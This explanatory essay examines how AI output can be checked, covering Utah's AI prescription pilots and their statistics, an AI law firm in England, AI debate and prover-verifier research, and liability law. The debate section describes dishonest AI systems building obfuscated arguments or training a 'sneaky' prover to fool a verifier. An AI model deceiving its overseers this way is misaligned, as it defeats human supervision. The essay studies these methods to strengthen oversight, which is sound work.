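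In early July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to automate them soon. The company later reported 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If each group of medicines needs 250 completed renewals to leave phase one, at most two groups could have left it by the end of September.

The company has also claimed 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* adds that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests were completed, which is a much smaller share, so the two figures probably count different things. A request might end before the AI makes any recommendation, for example because the name on the bottle does not match the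 patient's.

State officials regard a cautious system as a good sign. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that the AI was generally overcautious and that most disagreements carried mild risk. But caution can also harm patients. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for an appointment may have a stroke, and a count of wrongly approved renewals would not include that stroke.

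### The medical board's call for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on April 20, 2026, strongly recommending that the program be suspended. They objected that it automatically renewed medicines that can have side effects and interact with other drugs. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that members had learned of the program from the news and that officials had told them they had no say in it.

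The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role is advisory. Their main reason for continuing was that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the program was already operating safely.

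That was a good reason not to stop phase one. But the board was worried about the system renewing prescriptions without a doctor, and the state was defending the program with a safeguard it planned to remove. The officials said the company would have to show consistent safety before each new phase, so the standard for moving on is very important. Doctronic's agreement names several measures, including how often the doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them.

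In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen raised a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Citing an article by the legal scholar Michelle Mello, the group warned that review by doctors would become "episodic rather than continuous". Supporters of the pilot accept this description, since they want only occasional review once a system has passed its test, but they need to show that the test is good enough.

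The state did respond to some of the criticism. According to the slides, it removed one drug from the list, started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data. Until then, the state had relied on figures that Doctronic collected about its own product. (Drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA can inspect the sites and reanalyze the data.)

### Legion's gates and first prescriptions for acne

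Utah's agreement with Legion Health, in place by April 2026, sets minimum rates of agreement between doctors and the company's AI at two stages. The system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, the system must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors in the first 250 cases, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

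In October 2026 the state extended the approach to first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face and answers to a questionnaire, and can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. This is harder than renewing a prescription because no doctor has yet made a diagnosis. Nolla makes the task easier by letting the system choose only among treatments approved in advance. Patients who need oral medicines go to a clinician.

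| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Prescribe acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 | First 250 | First 100 |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to 500 |
| Later sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly, at random | 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure set | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |

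ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the terms of Nolla's pilot. In the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks, two doctors independently approve each prescription in advance. To advance, the company also needs zero serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The pilot began on October 5, so the doctors' advance approval could not have ended before early November. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two more pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, that had not begun by October 8. The state involved members of the medical board in developing Nolla's pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

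These agreements don't settle whether federal law allows the pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's review. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption that covers many tools for doctors. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

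### How much a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that rarely makes serious errors will often handle 250 cases without one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest rate at which that chance is still at least 5 percent, which is close to three divided by *n*.

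For 250 cases this gives 3/250, or about 1.2 percent. After all 1,250 cases in Doctronic's first two phases, the limit would fall to about 0.24 percent. For Nolla's first 100 patients, it would be about 3 percent. An error rate of 0.24 percent would mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Doctors renewing prescriptions at the end of a long day may make more, so a fair test would also measure their error rate.

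The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognize every serious error. If they catch only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4 percent, twice the earlier figure. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. A clean record on 250 antihistamine renewals would be almost no evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners.

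The system passes Legion's first gate with up to four disagreements in 250 cases, and the second with up to nine in 1,000. The first gate is not very selective. A system that agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time in the long run would pass it by luck about one time in eight, while one that agrees 99 percent of the time would fail about one time in nine. The second gate would almost always stop the 97 percent system, but only after it had issued about 30 prescriptions that a doctor later disputed.

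The gates also count every disagreement equally. Five disagreements about whether to renew for 60 or 90 days would stop Legion at the first gate, but a single renewal that could have killed the patient would not. Nolla's additional requirement of zero serious adverse events helps, and so do the risk ratings Doctronic gives to disagreements. Those ratings would be more convincing if someone outside Doctronic assigned them.

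### Why agreement with a doctor is not correctness

Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while Utah's pilots mostly measure whether a doctor agrees with the AI. A case therefore counts as a success if the AI and the doctor agree on a wrong answer, and counts against the AI if it is right and the doctor is wrong.

Legion's first gate, which measures agreement with the doctors, penalizes a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions about whether to renew, the doctors are right 950 times and the AI 990 times. If the AI's ten errors all fall on cases that the doctors also get wrong, the two agree on 960 cases. If none do, they agree on 940. Agreement is therefore between 94 and 96 percent, and the AI fails the gate. A system that matched every one of the doctors' decisions, including their 50 mistakes, would score 100 percent and pass.

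More generally, two parties who agree in more than 98 percent of cases must differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points. If the doctors are right 95 percent of the time, a system can meet the standard only if it is right between 93 and 97 percent of the time. The standard therefore excludes systems that are much better than doctors as well as those that are much worse.

Testers should look into disagreements between the AI and clinicians before counting them as errors. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the clinician had reached different diagnoses, and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 percent of them. A simple agreement score would count all of these as failures. This was a company study on a different task, so it does not show that the AI is better at renewals.

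Doctors also disagree among themselves. According to Utah's slides, the clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is better evidence than an agreement rate alone, because it accounts for how much the cases depend on judgment. It also suggests that a fixed gate can demand more agreement from the AI than doctors achieve with each other, as a 98 percent gate would if two doctors agreed on 97 percent of renewals. Doctronic's own figure of 97 percent would fail Legion's first gate.

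Doctors may also agree with the AI too readily. A doctor who sees its recommendation first may simply accept it (automation bias), and the reviewers in Doctronic's pilot work for the company. Testers could reduce this problem by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. They could also plant known errors among the cases and count how many the doctors catch, which would give the calculations above a measured catch rate instead of an assumed one.

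Better still, the state could randomly assign some patients to the AI and others to the usual process, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. Serious harm from a renewal is rare, so such a trial would need many thousands of patients to detect a difference, far more than Doctronic had served by September.

### What a sample can miss

Audits have to find problems that the first tests missed, but a small sample often contains no rare errors. Suppose 10,000 renewals contain 10 serious errors, and doctors review a random 10 percent. Each error has a 90 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With a 5 percent sample, which Doctronic's agreement also permits, the chance is about 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten errors, doctors would have to review about 26 percent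 of the renewals.

Finding one serious error in a sample of 1,000 renewals also leaves the total uncertain. The full 10,000 could contain only that one, or about fifty. The state would have to decide whether to suspend the program without knowing which number was closer to the truth.

Auditors can find more errors by focusing on the cases where errors are most likely. If all ten errors involve blood thinners, and these make up 1,000 of the renewals, reviewing every blood thinner renewal takes the same work as a random 10 percent sample and covers all ten errors. Nolla's plan includes some targeting, because a doctor will review every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician, in addition to the random sample. A random sample is still necessary because some errors will occur where nobody expected them.

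Even a perfect audit comes too late for some patients. If a doctor reviews a renewal three weeks after the AI issued it, the patient may have been taking the medicine the whole time. Utah's AI office seems to accept that the timing of review matters. On November 24, 2026, it posted a draft law that would sort medical AI by how much a clinician does before the system acts. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under the draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count.

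By that definition, patients in Doctronic's second and third phases get no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state. So the state still sees sampling as a way to supervise a system, but not as a substitute for a doctor's review of each patient's case.

Nonalgorithmic notes that from December 28, 2026, federal rules will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs. That will make it harder for hospitals to check the evidence themselves. Meanwhile, a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs clinical functions on its own.

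### When the system changes after the test

AI systems change often after approval, whereas a drug company cannot change a tablet's formula without telling the regulator. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. These updates may well make the system safer, but the 250 cases that doctors reviewed in phase one tested an earlier version. Requiring doctors to review another 250 cases after each major update would give the company a reason to avoid improvements, but without new reviews the test results would gradually stop applying to the system in use.

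A compromise is to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and repeat the doctors' review only if the results change. This is inexpensive, but a company that uses the same cases every time may end up tuning the system to them, so the regulator would have to keep some cases secret.

The same software can also perform differently when the patients change or doctors record information differently. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use and how to detect when it declines. The FDA's approval process developed around devices with one defined purpose, such as finding a tumor on a scan, whereas a general-purpose language model can summarize a record, translate a leaflet and suggest a diagnosis.

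In November 2025, Kellogg and colleagues proposed that hospitals monitor the capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarizing, reasoning and translating, instead of monitoring each task separately. If a model tends to leave negations out of its summaries, for example, "no history of stroke" might become "history of stroke" in a referral letter, a discharge note and a renewal decision. Each task alone might produce too few cases for anyone to notice the fault. If ten tasks each had 250 cases without an error, pooling them would lower the upper limit on the rate of a shared fault from 1.2 percent to about 0.12 percent. Pooling works only for faults that the tasks share, so the hospital would still have to test each task for faults specific to it.

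### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorized an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, under tighter limits than Utah's. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Its system drafts letters and court documents but takes no step without the client's approval. It may not propose case law, because the SRA considered the risk of hallucinated citations too high. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Co-founder Philip Young planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later.

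The plan resembles Utah's, but the work is easier to test. Small debt claims follow a standard pattern, and a reviewer can compare the amount, dates and parties with the invoice. The system does not use case law, so reviewers also avoid the hardest part of checking a brief, which is finding omitted precedents. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, since a plumber who is owed £800 probably cannot tell whether a claim form is legally sound.

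The SRA approved a firm whose solicitors it can discipline, and did not publish a score that the software had to reach. To approve a general brief-writing tool on measured accuracy, a regulator would need a large set of test briefs for which experts agreed on the right authorities. It would have to replace the briefs often, because a single new ruling can make a previously correct answer wrong. Testing is more practical for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a cited case supports a sentence.

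Strategic advice provides far fewer cases to check. A company that buys one competitor every two years would need 500 years to complete the 250 cases in Legion's first stage. Pooling decisions from many companies would give a regulator more cases, but those cases would differ in market, finances and timing, and the regulator would still need a way to decide which recommendations had been right.

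## The view that AI systems and opposing parties should check one another

A regulator can test an AI system only on questions whose answers someone already knows. Supporters of adversarial checking instead want a second party, human or AI, to look for mistakes in each piece of advice and show them to the person making the decision. They argue that judging a flaw someone else points out is easier than finding it unaided. A lawyer might search for hours without finding a missing precedent, but can read it in ten minutes once an opponent names it. A less capable judge could then supervise a more capable adviser, as long as another capable party has a reason to expose the adviser's mistakes.

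### Litigation and second opinions

Courts already rely on opponents to find each other's mistakes. Each side attacks the other's evidence, and a judge or jury who knows less than the expert witnesses decides the case. For this reason, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate between AI systems, considers legal argument a useful analogy. It adds that knowing when legal argument fails to reach the truth would help in designing debates for AI.

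Mutual checking can fail when the two sides have unequal resources. If a landlord's lawyers leave out a ruling that favors the tenant, a housing specialist representing the tenant will cite it, but a tenant without a lawyer probably won't know it exists. Money matters even when both sides have lawyers, because a rich client can pay for more arguments than a poor one can afford to answer.

In medicine, a patient can ask a second doctor to check a diagnosis. The second doctor usually gains nothing by proving the first one wrong, and so has less reason to mislead the patient than a lawyer has to mislead a court, but also less reason to search hard for a mistake. Doctors with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 10 of 100 patients who have it. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it in about one patient. But if both learned that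 the disease never occurs before the age of 40, and eight of the 100 patients are younger than that, both will miss it in at least those eight.

### Critique, decomposition, debate, consultancy and training

Suppose a tenant appeals an eviction, and an AI system drafts the brief for a lawyer who rarely handles housing cases. The brief argues that the landlord's notice was invalid because it came by email and the statute requires notice "in writing". It cites four real cases but omits a ruling from last spring in which the state's highest court held that an email counts as writing.

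With *AI critique*, the lawyer asks a second system what is wrong with the brief. If it names the spring ruling, the lawyer can look it up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write such criticisms. They compare the task to reviewing computer code, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. They also warn that a model may not express all its relevant knowledge in its criticisms. They trained the same models to answer and to criticize, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the answering model, but this means the critic also has the same gaps. If the model's training data ended before last spring and it has no access to a current database, it will omit the ruling when drafting the eviction brief and miss it again when criticizing it.

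*Decomposition* means splitting a question into parts that are easier to check. The lawyer can ask whether the four cases exist, whether each supports the sentence that cites it, whether the statute requires written notice, and whether a later court has decided otherwise. The first three questions can each be answered by opening a document. The last still requires legal research, and if nobody thinks to ask it, correct answers to the other three will not reveal the later ruling.

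Decomposition works better on a long chain of steps, such as a calculation of the rent owed. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure in which one party states the result at the halfway point and the opponent names the half that contains the error. They divide that half the same way and continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation with 1,024 steps would take ten rounds.

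In a *debate*, two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. In the eviction case, one system might answer that the notice was invalid, and the other that it was valid, citing the spring ruling. The first replies that the ruling concerned commercial leases, and the second quotes a paragraph that extends it to homes. The lawyer now has to read only that paragraph to see which system is right. The systems have followed one line of argument to a point that the lawyer can check, without covering everything a court might consider about emailed notices.

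In the original proposal, the AI systems choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one, whereas lawyers argue for whoever hires them. Irving and colleagues hope training will teach both systems to choose the right answer, because a system that defends wrong answers will keep losing. The trained system could then give advice without a debate each time. A lawyer checking a particular brief would still need to see the debate, or at least the opposing system's best objection.

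Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison, using questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted real quotations so that nobody could fake one. A consultant had twice the space and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judges could stop at any time, but lost points for each extra round. They did better with debate than with consultancy.

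In the eviction case, a consultant defending the brief could answer a question about recent rulings by describing several that are real but irrelevant. Without an opponent, nobody would mention the one that matters. People who ask a chatbot for advice are in a similar position, except that nobody assigns the chatbot an answer to defend. Researchers call this arrangement *open consultancy*.

*Prover-verifier training* is meant to make the adviser's answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested it on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, by rewarding it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They retrained the verifier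 on the new solutions and repeated the process.

The training is meant to produce a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts (*completeness*) and a verifier that rejects wrong solutions, even those written to fool it (*soundness*). If the method were applied to legal briefs, a sneaky prover might learn to leave out contrary rulings, and the verifier might learn to notice the omissions. But the training needs problems with known answers, which are hard to supply for legal appeals, though easy for arithmetic. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

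### The formal argument for debate

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only quick computations. The program can answer only easy questions by itself, but if one adviser proposes a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku puzzles.

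An opponent extends the range further. Let *q* be the question, *x* the adviser's statement, *y* the opponent's reply and *H* the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. In a debate with one statement and one reply, the adviser can win if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* for which the judge answers yes whatever the opponent replies. Each further round adds another statement and another reply. If longer questions get more rounds, perfect play lets the same judge settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every such problem.

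The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. In one of their examples, people would read only the few sentences of a long contract that the systems end up disputing. The method requires that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument.

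They also allow for questions on which people disagree. Suppose one system leaves a study out of a literature review and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find the study clearly flawed. If the other system objects, raters vote on whether the study is clearly flawed, and the first system wins if the result is close enough to its prediction.

### What debate assumes about the debaters and the judge

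Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two systems of equal ability, the right incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. In the eviction case, a system defending the right answer could lose because its outdated database lacks the spring ruling.

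A dishonest system can also make a lie hard to refute by splitting a simple claim into many difficult ones. It might support its reading of "in writing" with 60 statements about the history of the statute, one of them false. Its opponent may be sure there is an error but unable to find it. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent can then do no better than guess at random.

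*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, rather than find the false one. The first system must then name an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find the flaw, the opponent wins.

The drawback is that some correct arguments lose, because the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent statements to be true. If each has a 99 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has about an 82 percent chance, but at 97 percent each, that falls to about 54 percent. Few people could tell a 99 percent claim from a 97 percent one, so it seems reasonable to distrust such an argument even when it is correct.

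The judge can also be wrong. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and suggest training judges or taking a majority vote among several judges. Using a weaker AI as the judge would save labor, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results.

A judge's errors can multiply the mistakes made by systems that learn from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. The paper also presents problems that two opponents can never learn to solve but that cooperating systems learn after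 a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, so they do not show how much harm a judge's occasional errors would do in practice.

### How many checks justify accepting a claim

In September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc published *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which examines how many checks a person must make before accepting a claim from a single AI, without an opposing system. The number depends on two limits that apply to each round. The first is *q*, the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. The second is 1 − *c*, the highest chance that the person makes a mistake in the check, where *c* is the lowest chance that they carry it out correctly.

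A round exposes a false claim if the person carries out the check correctly and the check reveals the error. The chance of this is at least *c*(1 − *q*), so a false claim passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a 5 percent chance, the score must reach 20. This limit holds whatever strategy the AI uses. If the claim is false, the score cannot rise on average, so a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

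Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time (*q* = 0.5) and the reviewer carries out 95 percent of checks correctly (*c* = 0.95). A false claim then passes each round with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The score is about 13 after four passes and about 25 after five, so the reviewer can accept the claim after five. A reviewer's mistake can still make a true claim fail, but if the AI always supplies what the reviewer asks for, a true claim survives all five rounds at least 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77 percent. Extra rounds would make the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim, but would also give a true one more chances to fail.

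Zhang and colleagues give the example of a randomized test of whether someone has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly, which has *q* = 0.5. Checks on legal work are usually much weaker. Suppose an AI claims that all 30 citations in a brief support their sentences, and a reviewer reads one at random in each round. If one citation is bad, the reviewer has a 29 in 30 chance of missing it each round. With *c* still at 0.95, the reviewer would need 94 passed checks, so reading all 30 citations once would be much less work.

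Even 94 passes would provide no evidence about the missing ruling in the eviction case, because that ruling is not among the citations. For that error *q* is 1, so the formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0 = 1 and the score does not change.

Random checks save more work when a conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that a person can then check a single AI's work by sampling, without a debate. Suppose an AI concludes from 400 entries in a rent ledger that the tenant overpaid, and the conclusion would still hold if 20 of the entries were wrong. If more than 20 are wrong, a reviewer who checks 59 entries at random has at least a 95 percent chance of finding an error. Random checks save less work on the eviction brief, because one omitted ruling can defeat it.

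Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the values of *q* and *c*. The structure of a task can sometimes supply *q*, as it does for the 30 citations, but *c* depends on people and has to hold even when the AI presents its answers in a way that makes them hard to check. Nobody has measured *c* for legal or medical review. The guarantee also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgments.

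### What a statute, a diagnosis and a strategy allow

Adversarial checking needs decisive evidence that someone can show to the judge of the debate. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Statutory arguments often meet this condition because statutes and rulings are public. But when no court has decided the point, there is no decisive evidence to show, and the judge of the debate has to predict what a court would do.

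A biopsy or blood test may settle a diagnosis, but often nobody has done the test yet. Debate can still help by identifying the test that would distinguish between two diseases. In a debate about whether to enter a new market, a system can show the judge the size of the market but not how competitors will respond. Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a system that admits ignorance and can justify it, and on questions of strategy that may often be the honest answer. But they warn that debate is useless if a system can always win by saying that nobody can know.

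The checkers must also make different mistakes from one another. This is easiest in law, where a second system can search another current database and find a ruling that the first one missed. Two diagnostic systems may have learned from the same medical papers and work from the same patient record. If the record omits a symptom, neither can account for it, so a doctor who examines the patient may add more than a third system would. Avoiding shared mistakes is harder still in strategy, where AI systems trained on the same business books may recommend the same fashionable plan, and an executive who has read those books may find nothing wrong with it.

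Finally, the judge must not be swayed by fluent writing. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. An opponent that writes equally well removes some of the advantage of fluency, and a lawyer can compare a quoted ruling with what each side says about it. A family doctor choosing between two well-written accounts of a rare disease may have little besides the prose to judge by. An executive who asks whether to buy a competitor often already wants to, so may side with whichever system recommends it.

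## The view that liability should fall on whoever controls the system

Supporters of liability would let whoever pays for the mistakes decide how much checking is enough, rather than leave that decision to a signing professional, a regulator or a judge of debates. A company that has to compensate every patient its software injures will keep testing as long as testing costs less than the injuries it prevents. It may even conclude that nobody needs to read individual outputs, provided it pays when one does harm.

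On this view, the party that can prevent an error most cheaply should pay for it. The developer of a diagnostic program can find a fault once and fix it for every doctor who uses the program, whereas thousands of doctors would each have to look for it themselves. The developer also knows what data the program was trained on and what different hospitals have complained about.

Most companies would buy liability insurance, so their insurers would also have a reason to care about error rates. An insurer could charge less for a system with good test results, refuse to cover an untested use, or require a hospital to audit a sample of the system's output. Fire insurers have long offered lower premiums to get factories to install sprinklers.

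### Negligence and the cost of checking

In most legal systems, a professional who makes a mistake usually pays only for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. The owner owed a precaution if its burden *B* was less than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L*:

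*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to interpret test results. One result in 100 is wrong in a way that injures the patient, and the average loss is $30,000, so the expected loss is $300 per case. If a doctor can check a result in half an hour, at a cost of $100, the clinic is negligent under Hand's test if it skips the check. Later the clinic uses the system on harder cases, with the same error rate and average loss. A doctor now has to redo the whole analysis, which takes three hours and costs $600, so the clinic is no longer negligent if it skips the check.

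In 1,000 of these harder cases, ten patients suffer losses of $300,000 between them. None can recover anything, because the clinic did nothing unreasonable.

These figures hold only if the doctor catches every error. If the doctor catches a fraction *c* of errors, a check prevents an expected loss of *c* × *P* × *L*. At 60 percent, the half-hour check is worth $180 instead of $300, and below about 33 percent it is worth less than the $100 it costs. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors would therefore weaken a patient's claim that somebody should have reviewed the result.

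*Strict liability* makes a party pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. The clinic in the example would still skip the checks, because they would cost $600,000 and prevent only $300,000 of harm, but the ten patients would be compensated. The clinic would also look for cheaper precautions. If $100,000 of extra testing would halve the injuries, the clinic would save $50,000 by paying for it. Skipping that testing would also be negligent, but to prove negligence a patient would have to find out that the option existed and show what it would have cost.

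Strict liability could also discourage the use of a system that is safer than the people it replaces. Say that doctors working alone would injure 20 of the 1,000 patients, mostly through mistakes that no court would call negligent. If the AI's owner pays for all ten injuries it causes and the doctors pay for only two or three of their 20, a hospital may find the doctors cheaper. New Zealand avoids this imbalance by compensating medical treatment injuries from a public scheme regardless of fault, but this also removes much of the financial pressure to prevent injuries.

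### The Alabama heart-screening case

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal. The software labeled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. He died in October of an arrhythmia caused by an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise ever received them.

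Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In May 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the ruling in HeartWise's favor on negligence (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Justia). Under the license, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that it was the doctors' job to interpret scans, make diagnoses and refer patients to specialists.

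*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) says the developer escaped liability because of that license, but the court also had other reasons. It considered HeartWise responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software, and the widow had not alleged a failure in either. Her own cardiology expert said the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. However, the court revived the claim that HeartWise's advertising had misled Sampson, and it sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court.

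The ruling therefore lets a developer leave the interpretation of results to its customers, but does not protect a developer whose software is wrong. The next patient will have difficulty proving that a language model is wrong, because it has no list of written rules that an expert could read and criticize, as HeartWise's program did. But the developer of a system that writes the diagnosis itself would find it harder to compare its product, as HeartWise did, to an X-ray that a doctor still has to interpret.

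### Insuring a prescriber that is not a doctor

A license clause cannot leave the decision to a doctor when no doctor makes one, as in the later phases of Utah's prescription pilots. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility. Courts have not decided the question, mostly because hardly anyone has brought a case.

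Doctronic, the company in the first of these pilots, has bought what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's claim that the policy ensures the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. An insurer can agree to pay claims as if those standards applied, but only a court or legislature can decide whether they do. Even if they do, the standard for doctors is negligence, so a patient may get nothing if the AI makes a mistake that a careful doctor could have made.

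Insurers will find it harder to price liability cover for AI than for doctors. They have decades of data on claims against doctors, and doctors' mistakes are mostly independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim this year, expects about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If 1,000 clinics instead share one AI system, with a 1 percent chance of a fault that produces a claim at every clinic, the expected number is still ten, but the insurer has to be able to pay 1,000 claims. It will probably charge more or cap the amount it covers.

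A cap matters most when the company is small. A startup with $5 million in assets and $10 million of insurance cannot pay $100 million in damages, so damages above $15 million give it no further reason to be careful.

### Software as a product in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI. It replaces rules from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) says the directive also reduces the burden of proof. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to help most where technical complexity makes evidence hard to obtain,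 as it often does with AI.

People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* adds that the right to damages normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or up to 25 years after for injuries that appear late.

Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability for defective software, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This rule might not have helped Sampson's widow, because HeartWise's license gave the clinic the final decisions about patients instead of excluding liability for defects. A European developer could still give clinics the final decisions in its license. The patient would then have to argue that the software itself was defective, perhaps because the word "normal" led people to trust it too much.

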